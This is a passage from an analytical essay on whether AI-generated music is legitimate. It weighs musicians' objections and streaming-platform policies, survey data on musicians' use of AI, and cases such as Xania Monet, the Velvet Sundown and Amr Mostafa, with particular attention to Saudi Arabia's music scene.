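One objection to this view is that listeners can be moved by a song without knowing who made it. Suppose a woman cries at a ballad on the radio and learns the next day that AI generated it. Her tears were real, and the song did what sad songs are supposed to do. If music had to come from a singer's life, it is hard to see why she didn't notice that this song hadn't.

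Lurelin could reply that being moved by something is different from being told something by someone. A thunderstorm can move people, though no one is telling them anything. In his 1979 essay "Artistic Crimes," the philosopher Denis Dutton argued that we value a work partly as something a person achieved. A listener who admires a pianist's speed will feel cheated on learning that an engineer sped up the tape, even though the recording sounds the same as before. The woman with the radio might feel cheated in the same way.

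That reply supports labelling at least as well as it supports refusal. If the station had announced beforehand that the ballad was AI-generated, nobody would have cheated her, and she could have decided whether to listen.

Another objection is that songwriters often write about things that never happened to them, as most death metal lyricists do. Tolstoy anticipated this. If the boy has never met a wolf but has often been afraid of one, and he invents a meeting to share that fear, Tolstoy still calls it art. On his account, the maker can invent the event but must have felt the emotion.

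That version of the premise is more plausible, but it includes some people who use generators. A widower who has cried over his wife's death might write a prompt about her last summer, listen to forty results and keep the one that sounds like her. The singer Grimes, who is far friendlier to AI than Lurelin, gives humans roughly this role. According to the headline of *Grimes says AI can make music* (Herrera, 2026), she thinks AI can make music but humans must still tell the story.

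To exclude the widower, Lurelin would have to argue that too little of his grief reaches the recording. That argument has some merit. A singer decides how long to hold a note and where her voice gives way, while the widower wrote a few sentences and chose one of forty versions, and the software determined everything else. But this makes the objection a matter of degree. It is strong against a track made with one careless prompt, and much weaker against a songwriter who wrote and sang every word and generated a string part.

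Lurelin also asked how a machine could talk about culture when it never grew up. SZA made a more specific complaint, telling i-D that the Black music coming out of AI is "weird, stereotypical struggle music." A generator learns from recordings what songs about hardship tend to sound like, so a vague prompt may well produce the most typical features of other people's hardship. Human songwriters also write clichés about cultures they don't belong to, and a better generator might produce fewer. Fewer stereotypes would weaken SZA's complaint but not Lurelin's, because the generator still wouldn't have grown up anywhere.

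### Whether music needs other people

"Some of my greatest works have come from working with other people," Lurelin said, referring to musicians who trade ideas and producers who shape a performance. Bandcamp gave a similar reason when it banned AI music in January 2026, and MusicRadar's *Musicians are more than mere producers of sound* (2026) takes its title from Bandcamp's words.

Many musicians already work alone, though. Metal has many one-person projects in which a musician records the guitars and vocals in a bedroom and programs the drums. If music gets its value from collaboration, these records should be worth less than those by full bands, and few metal fans would accept that.

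One could answer that a solitary musician isn't really alone, because she learned from teachers and other people's records. Supporters of AI in music can use the same argument. Holly Herndon, an American composer who builds her own AI models, believes that creativity has always been collective, according to Scientific American. The newsletter currincy describes how she and her partner, Mat Dryhurst, invited 15 British choirs to sing from a shared songbook to build a choral model. The project brought far more people together to sing than most bands do.

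A better answer is that bandmates can object to a song, which a generator doesn't do. A drummer who dislikes a song can say so and refuse to play it that way, and she will have to perform the result on stage. A generator returns another version whenever the user asks. Someone who replaces a drummer with software loses the drummer's objections as well as the drumming, and the objections may have been more valuable. This doesn't show that solitary music is worse, but it gives a songwriter who has people to work with a reason to keep working with them.

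For songwriters who have nobody to work with, at least in Saudi Arabia, Lurelin says the country's growing music infrastructure offers newcomers another path through collaboration and performance. That argument will be more persuasive to a guitarist in Riyadh than to one in a village with no other musicians.

Musicians have worried before about machines that let people have music without other people. In 1942 the American Federation of Musicians stopped its members from making records, largely because it feared that records and jukeboxes were taking work from live players. IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Considering Generative AI in Art and Content Creation* (2026) compares the present argument to that dispute. Recording did replace many live players, but it also gave later musicians, including Lurelin, a way to reach people they would never meet. The precedent doesn't justify dismissing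 the worry, though it suggests that people find new ways to collaborate around a new machine.

### Whether generators erode skill

DJ El Fuego, a Saudi producer who supports some uses of AI, told Arab News that if musicians become "completely dependent on AI," later generations may gradually lose the ability to play, write and compose. Tac El-Mohandes, a producer in Dubai, connects skill with originality. He told Khaleej Times that the artists whose work went into the models "did their 10,000 hours," a popular figure for the practice that mastery takes. He added that "everyone's 10,000 hours looks different, and that's what creates new music." On this view, practice teaches technique and also leads musicians who started with the same records to sound different from one another.

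People gave similar warnings about drum machines and samplers. A drum machine lets someone make a record without learning the drums, but people still learn the drums, and producers have developed a new skill in programming beats. Perhaps people will also keep learning instruments as prompting becomes a skill.

The music technology site CDM answers that sampling "involved a lot of human input and manipulation." A hip-hop producer has to find two good seconds on an old record, cut them out, change their pitch and build a beat around them, and she gets better at this over the years. Someone who prompts an AI can also get better at describing music and choosing among results. But choosing is a listener's skill, and practicing it probably would not teach a person to write a melody.

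Some experimental evidence comes from outside music. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2025), Kumar and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,100 participants in total. Some used a language model for short creative exercises, such as thinking of unusual uses for an object, while others worked alone. Everyone then worked without help. People did better while using the model, but afterwards they did no better than those who had worked alone, and in some comparisons they did worse.

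*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) found a larger effect among nearly a thousand Turkish high school students. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher during practice than students without one, but 17 percent lower on a later exam taken without it. Another group used a version that gave hints instead of answers, prepared with teachers' help. Their practice scores rose by 127 percent, and most of the harm on the exam disappeared.

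Neither experiment tested musicians or followed anyone for the years it takes to learn an instrument. But the likely explanation, that people don't practise what software does for them, applies quite well to music. A song generator is closer to the chatbot that gives answers than to the one that gives hints, so the evidence supports keeping generators away from students who are trying to learn to write songs. It is much less relevant to a 50-year-old who was never going to take up the piano and now makes songs from prompts, because he had no skill to lose.

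Antonoff's objection would hold even if generators did no harm to anyone's skill. He wrote that he and his band had "never been looking for this work to become quicker or easier" and that they make music precisely for its randomness and magic (Graves, 2026, *Jack Antonoff Calls Creating Music a "Holy Process," AI Prompters "Godless Whores"*). This is an excellent reason for Antonoff not to use AI, but a weaker one for anyone else. A ban needs a reason that applies to people who don't share his idea of what music is for.

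### What a refusal covers

Musicians use many AI tools that don't generate songs. Pitch correction raises a singer's flat notes to the right pitch. Mastering software adjusts the loudness and tone of a finished mix. Stem separation splits a recording into parts such as vocals, drums and bass. Developers typically train a stem splitter on songs for which they have the separate parts, so that it learns to estimate how much of the combined sound came from the singer.

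Some people reject any use of AI in music. The IEEE Signal Processing Society calls this "contamination theory," the belief that any amount of AI, even software that removes wind noise, irredeemably taints a work. The theory draws on complaints about how companies obtained their training data and whether they paid for it, so it has more to do with consent than with Lurelin's arguments about feigned emotion, which don't apply to a wind-noise filter.

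Lurelin used the word "generative," which as usually defined excludes these tools, but his arguments also apply to them. If producers who shape a performance are part of what gives music its value, then software that replaces a mixing engineer removes some of that value. The argument from skill also applies to pitch correction, since a singer who always uses it has less reason to learn to sing in tune. Someone who applies these arguments consistently might therefore worry more about AI mixing than the platforms with bans do.

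Bandcamp bans music that AI generated "wholly or in substantial part," which covers more than music made mainly by AI. CDM welcomed the decision but pointed out that Bandcamp hadn't defined "generative AI." Musicians on Bandcamp were releasing pieces made with chance procedures and with neural networks they trained themselves long before Suno let people generate songs from prompts. Yamaha's singing software Vocaloid now uses machine learning as well.

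Subvert, a member-owned cooperative music platform, has tried to be more exact. According to Subvert's *AI Policy*, 68 members wrote 352 forum posts about the rules between May 2025 and March 2026. The resulting rules depend on who originated the creative content. Subvert bans songs whose composition, vocals, arrangement or core sound came from a generator, and its reviewers don't count selecting or lightly editing a generator's output as origination. It also bans AI-generated cover art. It allows mastering, mixing, pitch correction and noise reduction without disclosure. The policy doesn't mention stem separation, but its general test allows tools that adjust audio without originating anything.

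Musicians can petition Subvert for an exception, for instance if they trained a model only on their own work or if a disability substantially limits their ability to make music by conventional means. The disability exception is a significant concession because it implies that a person can express herself through an AI tool, which Lurelin's premise in its strictest form rules out.

Distributors have their own rules, which don't always match. They might differ, for example, on a song that a songwriter writes and sings but that has AI-generated strings throughout.

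- eMastered would refuse it, because it can't distribute a track if AI generated any part of the music or vocals.
- Subvert would probably refuse it too, unless she won an exception.
- At MusicHub, the answer would depend on whether the strings count as a substantial part of the recording, such as its main instrumental backing.
- Tidal would accept it. From 9 December 2026 it will remove music made entirely with AI instead of only withholding royalties, but it will still allow AI-assisted tracks, as Giella (2026), in *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music*, reported.
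- Bandcamp might go either way, depending on what it means by "substantial."

eMastered would, however, distribute a song with AI-written lyrics if people made all the audio. For Lurelin, who cares about who is telling the story, that might well be worse than the strings.

The rules mostly allow musicians to use AI for ordinary production work. Mastering The Mix's *Beatport Banned AI Music. Here's What Every Platform Actually Does Now* concludes that no major platform penalises a person for AI mastering or stem separation. Mastering The Mix sells mastering software, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but eMastered and MusicHub both explicitly allow AI mastering, and eMastered also allows stem separation. At least one distributor, iMusician, is an exception. In *AI in Presonus Studio One*, a thread on its forum, a musician called Andi asked about using AI stem separation to mix live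 versions of his own songs and was told that iMusician might refuse music "altered using AI tools."

Herndon thinks all such lines will fail. "The human / AI binary is not going to hold," she wrote after Bandcamp announced its ban, in posts that Stereogum (2026) collected. She called the ban a "tourniquet" and predicted that people would generate songs and then put "a human filter" on them. A singer might learn a generated song and record it with a real band. Subvert's rule covers that case in principle, but its reviewers would have to find out that a generator had composed the song.

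A blurred line can still be useful. Speed limits are somewhat arbitrary, but drivers mostly know when they are well over them. The harder problem is proving that a musician has crossed the line. Mastering The Mix cites reports from February 2026 that Bandcamp had deleted musicians' entire catalogues on suspicion alone, in at least one case apparently because of AI-looking cover art and a fast release schedule.

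Subvert's reviewers give a lot of weight to whether a musician can describe specifically how she made a song. This test is sensible for a small cooperative, though it favours articulate people. Tidal could not practically interview everyone. It found that 43 percent of the tracks it received over 90 days were wholly AI-generated, and the share passed 60 percent on 6 November. Stereogum's *Tidal Bans AI-Generated Music* (2026) reports that Tidal will therefore enforce its ban through distributors' labels and its own detection tools, and that the vast majority of the tracks Tidal had tagged as AI had never been played.

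## The view that AI may assist a musician but not replace one

DJ El Fuego shares some of Lurelin's worry about musicians who can no longer play, but he is happy for software to help finish a record. He told Arab News that he supports "the fair use of AI" if it doesn't get in the way of the artist's own instincts. He was referring to mastering, audio engineering and mixing, which means balancing the recorded parts. Independent musicians often can't afford a professional for this, and he thinks newcomers could also learn production techniques from AI.

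Mutasem Abualsalqan, a guitarist in Saudi Arabia who performs as Mutscore, is stricter. "Writing and composing come from the artist's feelings," he said. "AI doesn't have feelings." He accepts AI for organising musical ideas, for checking whether a new piece accidentally resembles an existing one, and for writing out tablature, which shows a guitarist which string and fret to press. He starts from the same premise as Lurelin but applies it only to writing and composing, not to tasks such as writing out tablature, which require no feelings.

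MDLBEAST Records, a Saudi label launched in 2020, allows AI at the stage where Mutscore excludes it. In Arab News' *How AI is transforming music discovery and production in Saudi Arabia* (2025), Matthew Dicks, the label's executive director of music and talent, praised AI for "sparking initial creative inspiration," such as a first beat, a musical bar or "a legitimate sample." He ruled out copying other people's work. In August 2026 Arab News described the sample as "royalty-cleared," a more specific term than Dicks had used. A label clears an ordinary sample by getting permission from whoever owns the recording and the song. A generated sample may have no such owner, so it isn't obvious whose permission would make it legitimate.

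The Riyadh musician Lun, who had never used AI in his music, told Arab News that he saw no harm in an artist using it when stuck, to "compile ideas." But if AI writes a song "from A to Z," he said, the artist hasn't composed it, "regardless of how they spin it." These comments leave open how much AI an artist can use and still be the composer.

### Why cheap production and lessons matter in Saudi Arabia

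Saudi Arabia used to ban music from public spaces. *Out of Thin Air but More than a Mirage* (Abdelrahim, 2024) reports that traditional and popular scenes carried on underground and online, so the country already had musicians when the government lifted the ban on public performance. But it didn't have enough venues or event companies for the concerts the state now wanted. The first MDLBEAST Soundstorm festival took place near Riyadh in December 2019. Since then the state has quickly built arenas and festival sites, and it is also trying to develop a recorded-music industry.

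Abdelrahim reports planned spending of $64 billion between 2018 and 2028, which he assigns to both "the entertainment sector" and "the music sector" in the same sentence. He probably means entertainment, since the most expensive project he describes, at about $40 billion, includes theme parks and shopping malls.

DJ El Fuego's argument for AI mixing is stronger for a songwriter in a small Saudi town than for one in Nashville. A 25-year-old in such a town probably had no music lessons at school, and she may not know anyone who could mix her songs at a price she can afford. Builders reportedly finished one Riyadh arena in 60 days, but training a mixing engineer takes longer. According to Ajel, the national music strategy includes more than 130 recording studios and rehearsal facilities, along with music teaching in every kindergarten and school, but children who start lessons under that plan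 won't be professionals for many years.

The Saudi Music Commission, a government body, launched a teaching platform called MusiqAI in November 2024. Arab News' *Saudi Music Commission launches self-learn digital platform for budding musicians* (2024) called it the first of its kind in the Arab region. According to MEA Tech Watch's *Saudi Music Commission Launches MusiqAI, a Digital Platform for Learning Music* (2024), students work at their own pace, can earn certificates and can contact human trainers. They can learn Western instruments such as the piano, or Arab ones such as the oud (a lute) and the qanun (a plucked zither).

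It is less clear how much of the teaching AI does. Gulf News' *Saudi Arabia launches digital platform for music education* described streamed video courses, whereas Arab News described real-time AI feedback and personalised lesson plans. Either way, the student still has to play the oud herself. Software that flags a late entry doesn't practise for her, so even someone who fears for musicians' skills has little reason to object.

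### One song, stage by stage

Suppose a songwriter in Jeddah wants to record a song about her grandmother's house, and AI could help her at every stage. The table shows where each of the four would probably object to her using it. None of them has commented on every stage, so the entries marked "probably" are inferences from the reasons they gave.

| Stage | DJ El Fuego | Mutscore | MDLBEAST Records | Lun |
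|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening beat | Only if her own instincts lead | Probably not | Yes | Only if she is stuck |
| Lyrics | Only if her own instincts lead | No | Unclear | Only if she is stuck |
| Melody | Only if her own instincts lead | No, but AI may write it down or check it | Yes, for a bar or phrase | Only if she is stuck |
| Backing parts | Unclear | Probably not | Yes, for a legitimate sample | Only if she is stuck |
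| Vocals | Unclear | Unclear | Probably not, if they copy another singer | Unclear |
| Mixing | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Probably |
| Mastering | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Probably |

MDLBEAST and Mutscore disagree most clearly about the opening beat. Say a musician asks a generator for a slow rhythm on hand drums and likes the third result. For MDLBEAST this is a good use of AI, because the beat gets her started and she writes the rest. Mutscore could answer that she has already let software do some of the composing, because the beat sets the tempo and feel that every later line has to fit. In MDLBEAST's favour, a first beat is also the easiest part to throw away. If she writes a chorus that needs a faster rhythm, she can delete the beat before anyone hears it.

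DJ El Fuego and MDLBEAST both describe AI as a helper, but MDLBEAST has endorsed using it at the start of the creative process, while DJ El Fuego prefers tools used after a track is written. Those tools can't change a chord, but they affect how the whole track sounds.

She writes the lyrics herself, then gets stuck on the melody. A passage as short as the single bar in Dicks's example can still be important to a tune. The four notes that open Beethoven's Fifth Symphony take up two bars. If a generator supplied the two bars that everyone hums, she could truthfully say that she wrote 95 percent of the tune, and Lun might still feel that she hadn't composed it.

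Mutscore's resemblance check also affects the melody. If the check shows that her chorus sounds like an old hit, she may change a few notes, but the software doesn't write the new ones. It can only compare her chorus with the music it has access to, so it may miss an obscure recording. Noor Al-Faraj, a data and AI specialist at IBM, warned in Arab News' *How AI is transforming music and preserving legends* (2025) that a generator might accidentally copy existing music too closely. Mutscore's check would therefore be especially useful to people who generate beats and phrases, which he doesn't want to do.

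She needs a bass line for the backing. Mutscore would probably count writing one as composing, but in many bands the bassist makes up the bass line, so the generator would be doing a bassist's job rather than hers.

Comments by Atheer Al-Amoudi, DJ El Fuego, Mutscore and Lun don't settle whether a singer who records her own lead vocal should use software to correct her pitch or generate a choir behind her. Al-Amoudi, a musician, comes closest to addressing this. She told Arab News that AI could become a shortcut for "lazy artists" who sell their voice input and let editors make whatever music they like. DJ El Fuego approves of using AI for mixing and mastering, and the reasons Mutscore and Lun give for their views offer them no obvious grounds to object.

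### How many musicians use AI, and for what

Surveys of musicians give very different estimates of how many use AI. In LANDR's *How Musicians Really Use AI* (2025), 87 percent of respondents used it in at least one part of their work. In Tracklib's *Global study reveals music producers are rejecting AI* (2025), published a day later, the figure was 32 percent.

Much of the gap probably comes from whom each company surveyed and what it counted. LANDR sells AI mastering and surveyed its own community, where anyone who had used its main product was already an AI user. It also counted promotional uses such as cover art and captions. According to Ari's Take's *New Study Reveals 87% of Producers Already Use AI Tools*, 79 percent used AI for technical tasks, 66 percent for creative ones and 52 percent for promotion. Tracklib asked only about current use in music production. It also sells samples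 of human-made music, so its customers may like AI less than most.

Five other surveys help to fill in the picture:

- Muse Group's *Real musicians on AI in music* (2026) covers users of the company's software, which includes the audio editor Audacity.
- Water & Music's *Tools, Not Tricks* (2026) is a study for Moises, whose app separates songs into stems.
- Sonarworks, which sells studio software and an AI vocalist, commissioned the survey that Inglis, in *AI & Music Tech In 2026*, reported for the magazine Sound On Sound.
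- SGAE's *Estudio sobre el impacto económico y social de la IA* (2025) and Teosto's *Survey* (2025) come from the Spanish and Finnish societies that collect royalties for songwriters.

| Survey | Who answered | When | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LANDR | 1,241 music makers from its community | Sept–Oct 2025 | 87%, including for promotion |
| Muse Group | 1,200 users of its products | March 2026 | 70% in the last three months |
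| Water & Music | 1,525 musicians, about 80% found through Moises | Nov–Dec 2025 | 67% in the past year |
| Inglis | Almost 1,200 music creators, over 70% of them experienced professionals | Published Feb 2026 | About 20% regularly, and almost half occasionally |
| Teosto | 1,108 Finnish music professionals | Dec 2024–Jan 2025 | 47% ever |
| SGAE | 1,257 members | Dec 2024–Jan 2025 | 34% ever |
| Tracklib | 1,734 producers | Published Nov 2025 | 32% currently |

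SGAE and Teosto have no AI tools to sell, which makes their figures more trustworthy in that respect, but the figures are almost two years old. Most of the SGAE members who had used AI said they had only tried it out. None of these samples represents Saudi musicians well. Only 9 percent of Water & Music's respondents, for example, were in Asia.

The survey results are more consistent on what musicians use AI for. Among the AI users in the Water & Music study, 71 percent had used it to separate stems, 44 percent to practice, 40 percent to generate backing tracks and 32 percent to mix or master. Fewer had used it for melody or chord ideas (28 percent), whole songs from a prompt (24 percent) or lyrics (22 percent). Moises recruited most of these people, so the figure for stems is probably too high for musicians in general. But stem separation was also the most common use among AI users in Tracklib's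 survey, at 75 percent, followed by mastering at 54 percent.

Whole-song generation is less common. The 24 percent in the Water & Music study equals 16 percent of all participants, and only 6 percent of Tracklib's producers used fully generative tools. LANDR found that 29 percent used song generators, mostly to make parts such as vocals or instruments. Rowland (2025) reports in *New Survey Reveals How 87% of Artists Really Use AI* that 51 percent of beginners used them, compared with one in four professionals.

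When Muse Group asked its users which uses of AI were acceptable, fewer approved as AI took over more of the writing. Seventy percent accepted AI for cleaning up audio and 55 percent for mixing or mastering suggestions, but only 37 percent for lyrics and 32 percent for finishing a song automatically. Half accepted generated drum patterns, a split that closely resembles the Saudi disagreement over the opening beat.

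Muse Group announced its survey results under the headline *Do Musicians Really Hate AI?*, with the claim that 82 percent don't want AI generating their music. It reached 82 percent by counting everyone who didn't choose "generation, as long as I can guide and edit it" when asked where AI belonged in their work, including people who weren't sure. Counting only the answers that plainly exclude generation gives 51 percent. Yet when asked directly about generative AI in the same survey, 67 percent said they were open to it and 17 percent were opposed. Musicians' answers about generation evidently depend a lot on how the question is worded, so no single percentage is strong evidence of their views.

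These surveys suggest that resistance to AI will not fade as younger musicians take over. In Muse Group's survey, people aged 18 to 24 were the most opposed to AI features, at 28 percent. In Finland, 75 percent of music professionals under 35 had a negative attitude to AI in music.

### What counts as assistance

Muse Group sorts AI into assistive tools, which help with technical tasks, suggestive tools, which offer options such as chords, and generative tools, which create new content. The last two categories overlap, because software has to generate a chord before it can suggest one. The chord is a suggestion because the musician can reject it. A songwriter who accepts every suggestion has let the software write the song, even if the tool is labeled suggestive.

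The line between technical and creative work is also blurry. In Jamaica in the 1970s, King Tubby made new music at the mixing desk by cutting out vocals and adding heavy echo to the drums. Many electronic producers shape a track's sound while they write it, so mixing is part of their composing. A rule that forbids AI composing but allows AI mixing is therefore workable for a singer with a guitar, but much less so in DJ El Fuego's own profession.

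DJ El Fuego proposes another test, that AI "should help artists develop their skills, not replace them." The same mastering program can pass this test for a musician who compares the versions, sees that the software turned down the bass and does it herself next time, but fail it for one who clicks a button and uploads the result. More than half of Muse Group's respondents expected AI tools to list what they had changed, and such a list would at least make learning possible. But the test is very demanding if it applies to everyone, since many singers never meant to learn mastering and would otherwise have paid an engineer.

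Heavy editing causes a further problem. Suppose the songwriter in Jeddah keeps the rhythm of her generated beat for a week, rewrites half of it, and then has a friend play the new version on real drums, so that no generated sound is left on the record. Lun would probably accept this, since the songwriter used AI for ideas and came up with an original part. Mutscore might still object to where the rhythm came from, but she may not be able to say how much of the generated rhythm is left.

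Now suppose she writes the whole song alone on her guitar, uploads a rough recording to a generator and gets back a full production with a synthetic singer and band. Mutscore's stated reason supports this version, because the words and melody came from her feelings. But a service that judges recordings by their sound would not flag the first song and might treat the second as wholly AI-generated. Tidal, for example, could remove it. "Assistance" can mean that a human wrote the song or that humans made the recording, and people who use the word don't always say which they mean.

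Tracks that mix human work with AI audio are fairly common. According to Simpson in *Nearly 40% of music released last month used AI*, SubmitHub, a platform where musicians send songs to playlists and blogs, analysed more than a million tracks. Its detector classed 23.2 percent as fully AI-generated and another 15.3 percent as containing AI audio that people had modified or processed. When SubmitHub asked artists whose 2026 releases it had flagged, 31 percent said they had used no AI tools. The detector may have been wrong about some of them. Others may have lied, bought a sample without knowing it was AI-generated, or thought of their software as just another effect.

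### Whether help with mixing displaces engineers

DJ El Fuego's case for AI mixing is that professional help is expensive. But that expense is somebody else's income.

In a hypothetical group of 100 songwriters with one song each to mix, only 20 would pay an engineer's $300 fee. If all 100 use AI software instead, 80 songs get a better mix than they would have had, and engineers lose $6,000. So AI can help many musicians who would never have hired anyone while still taking work from the people others would have hired. Which effect is bigger depends on how many songwriters would have paid, and that will vary from place to place.

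Some musicians do seem to be spending less on work they would otherwise have paid for. In the Water & Music study, 20 percent of AI users said AI had reduced their costs for studio time or session musicians (players hired by the day). Inglis reports that a significant number of respondents saw basic mixing skills, such as balancing a track and correcting its tone, as becoming optional, but expected specialists in analogue recording to fare better. Engineers can also use AI to take on more songs, so cheaper mixes needn't always mean fewer jobs.

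The same problem arises with performers. "I use AI as if it was a band of session musicians," one LANDR respondent said. Another, who sings badly, uses voice generation to avoid "having to get someone else to sing." Both could accurately call this assistance, but the bassist and singer they would otherwise have hired would probably call it replacement. A rule against replacing musicians mainly protects the artist whose name is on the song unless it also covers the performers that artist would have hired.

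Musicians may also find it hard to keep AI in a supporting role once their competitors stop doing so. Siddiq Malik, a filmmaker who uses AI in music, told Arab News that the aim was to amplify human creativity, not replace it. He also warned that creators who don't embrace AI risk competing with it, "which will be impossible." If he is right, musicians who would rather pay a drummer may have to use AI anyway.

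Saudi Arabia has fewer established engineers to displace than countries with older music industries, but it is trying to train more. The strategy that Ajel described aims for more than 65,000 jobs across the music sector by 2030. New engineers often learn through low-paid work for beginners who can't afford anyone better, and AI mixing is most attractive to those customers. If a songwriter in Jeddah uses AI to save $100 on her first single, an apprentice may lose a first job and the experience needed to become an engineer she may want to hire in ten years.

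## The view that songs generated from prompts are legitimate music

Some people would let software sing a song and play every instrument, as well as mix it. People who release such songs attended the first AI Music Awards in Los Angeles in November 2026. The hosts told them that whenever a new machine changed how music sounded, "somebody said it wasn't real music," as Lawrence reported in *Xania Monet Wins Four at the First AI Music Awards* (2026). The singer Eric Bellinger, who shared a prize with his own AI persona, said that music had no rules before AI, and added, "I don't think the rules should start right now."

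People who defend generated songs argue that generators let more people make music, and that directing a generator and choosing among its outputs are creative work. They also compare generators to synthesizers, as Spotify did, but that comparison is weak because somebody had to play the synthesizer.

### The argument from access

Gift Lubele, who also works on music AI, released what Diphoko (2025) called South Africa's first AI-generated album in *The hit song this December may be from the 1st AI-generated Amapiano*. Lubele says he wants to democratise a process that Diphoko describes as reserved for people with access to expensive studios. That claim is odd for amapiano, a South African style of house music, since many of its producers started on cheap home computers. Instead, a generator saves people the years it takes to learn to sing and play, or the cost of hiring others who can.

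The argument is most persuasive when applied to people who can't acquire those skills at all. Parkinson's disease has largely taken away London songwriter Samuel Smith's ability to play guitar. Fortune (2026) reports that he used music generators to make demo arrangements of an instrumental called "Horizon" to show the musicians who recorded it what he had in mind.

Many people who dislike generated songs would accept "Horizon", which is an AI-assisted track. A songwriter with the same illness as Smith but no money for musicians would have to stop at the demo unless she generated the rest. It seems harsh to call his piece legitimate and hers illegitimate when the main difference is that he could find people to play it.

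This is a good reason to let her make the song and share it. It doesn't show that Spotify should recommend the song or pay her from the royalty pool. Those claims would need a separate argument about what listeners want and what other musicians lose.

### Choosing and directing

Someone who generates a song can choose the subject and the voice, reject thirty versions and ask for a new chorus. A film director makes similar choices, and people call the film hers even if she doesn't act, operate the camera or write the music. Timbaland, who produced "Promiscuous," has embraced AI as a cure for what he considers a "boring" time in music, according to JIPEL, a law journal at New York University. He is a strategic adviser to Suno and has founded an AI record label, so he has a financial interest in others sharing his view.

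Universal Music Group told the US Copyright Office that a person who prompts a song is no more its author than someone who asks a musician friend to "write me a pretty love song in a major key," Bounding Into Comics reported.

Both comparisons fit some users. A director can tell an actor to pause before a line, watch the result and ask for a shorter pause. Somebody who types "sad ballad" and uploads the first result has done much less, and is closer to the person with the obliging friend. As generators provide more control over individual notes and phrases, more users could work like directors.

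A defender of generated songs could also accept Universal's comparison, since the friend's love song is still a real song even though the person who asked for it didn't write it. On this view, a generated song can be worth hearing whether or not anyone deserves credit as its author, but the person who prompted it shouldn't claim to have written it.

### Xania Monet

Xania Monet is an AI R&B singer created by Telisha "Nikki" Jones, a poet from Mississippi. Jones writes the lyrics, and Suno generates the vocals and instruments. Because a person writes the lyrics, it is easy to answer Lurelin's question about how anyone could tell a story without having lived, but his question about singing the blues without being able to cry is harder to answer because no person is singing.

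Monet's "How Was I Supposed to Know?" reached Billboard sales and radio charts, which rank songs against each other but don't show how many people heard them. The project signed with Hallwood Media in September 2025. JIPEL calls this a $3 million record deal, whereas Lawrence writes that a bidding war "reportedly reached $3 million." Lawrence's wording is safer because artists don't always accept the highest bid, and record companies often pay part of an advertised sum only if later albums appear.

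The R&B singer Kehlani objected that AI can sing a whole song and make the whole beat, and that the people using it "don't ever have to credit anyone." Jones is publicly known as Monet's lyricist, which answers part of the complaint. But the singers whose recordings trained Suno to generate R&B vocals get no credit, and several musicians and labels are suing the company over its training.

By November 2026, Monet was the most successful act at the AI Music Awards, winning four of the five prizes she was nominated for, including Song, Artist and Album of the Year. The voters were verified artists in the organiser's own registry, so the prizes show her standing among people who make AI music, not among the public.

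Monet has had less success with radio companies. Romel Murphy, who promoted her to stations, told the audience that iHeartRadio had removed her because she is AI, and accused it of trying to "gate-keep" what people hear. Radio stations reject most songs, and nobody has a right to airplay, but if Murphy's account is correct, iHeartRadio removed a song because an AI sang it rather than because of the song itself.

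### The Velvet Sundown

Unlike Jones, the Velvet Sundown's creators hid their use of AI. On 1 July 2025, when the band was already a success on Spotify, the Italian newspaper Il Post reported in *Forse questa band non esiste* ("Perhaps this band doesn't exist") that everything about the band pointed to AI.

By the end of that month the band had passed one million monthly listeners, and its profile disclosed the use of AI. As The Straits Times reported in *Singapore music-makers like Yung Raja and Jack Neo in tune with AI* (2025), the profile described the band as an "ongoing artistic provocation" and a "synthetic music project guided by human creative direction," and said that AI had supported the composing, the vocals and the images. The word "supported" is vague enough to cover both a songwriter who wrote every melody and generated the performances, and someone who typed a one-line prompt.

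The creators could say that a provocation about authenticity only works if people believe it at first. That may be true, but the listeners hadn't agreed to take part, and the band was collecting streams while misleading them.

People also deceived listeners long before AI. The pop duo Milli Vanilli lost a Grammy in 1990 after it emerged that other singers had performed on their album. Those singers were human and the songs had not changed, yet many fans felt cheated. This suggests that people object to lying about who made the music, and Monet's career shows that an AI singer can find an audience without lying about this. Anonymity is a lesser problem. The creator of Slime Dot, a rapper who won two of the AI Music Awards, has not come forward, but people who see an avatar collect an AI prize are unlikely to mistake it for a person.

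Open disclosure wouldn't satisfy everyone. DW's *AI music creates unease as it tops the charts* (November 2025) described listeners and musicians who were unsettled because they couldn't tell AI music from human music. Disclosure on an artist's profile does little for a listener who hears the song in a playlist and never opens the profile.

The Velvet Sundown's position on Spotify is probably weaker now, because the AI Persona rule would by default keep it out of the Discover Weekly playlists that helped make it popular. It is unclear how much of its audience has stayed.

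In July 2026, musicians formed a tribute to the band and re-recorded its songs, according to *I'm giving all the profits to real musicians, whose work AI stole* (Borg, 2026). They aim to give the profits to "real musicians," so they are assuming that the songs are good enough to sell. They evidently object more to how the songs were made than to how they sound.

### Amr Mostafa

In December 2025, the established Egyptian composer Amr Mostafa released "Be3teeny Leh," featuring Ziad Zaza and Moataz Mady, which he had partly composed with AI tools. He has worked with the pop star Amr Diab and won a Best Composer prize, according to Roya News' *Amr Mostafa wins the Best Composer award*.

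*Between Oud and Algorithm* (Osho-Williams, 2026) quotes Mostafa as saying at a Cairo festival, "If you prompt AI well, it gives something unique." He added that it was "recycling music you've heard before," which makes it familiar. A new tune can be made of familiar phrases, and pop composers often want that, so the two remarks don't quite contradict each other. But the second sounds much like what critics say about generators.

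Mostafa can also judge what a generator produces. Much Arab music uses maqams, systems of scales and melodic phrases that often include notes between adjacent piano keys. A trained composer can hear when a generator has replaced such a note with an ordinary piano pitch, and can correct it or discard the result. Beginners, who gain the most new abilities from generators, might not notice. Wael ElMahallawy, who teaches Arab music theory at the American University in Cairo and uses AI for backing tracks himself, warned that relying on AI to learn the maqams could make music repetitive and cause musicians to lose their identity.

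Mostafa had earlier used AI to imitate the late Egyptian singer Umm Kulthum in a teaser for another song. According to Egypt Independent, the producer Mohsen Jaber said nobody should dare to evoke her voice this way, and Mostafa replied that the clip stated that the voice was artificial. This disclosure addressed the concern about deception, but Umm Kulthum could no longer give permission for the imitation.

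### Low effort and sheer volume

Many people object to generated songs because they take so little work. Defenders can reply that a song's value to listeners doesn't depend on how long it took to make, and that songwriters sometimes finish a great song in ten minutes. Jones may well spend longer on a lyric than some bands.

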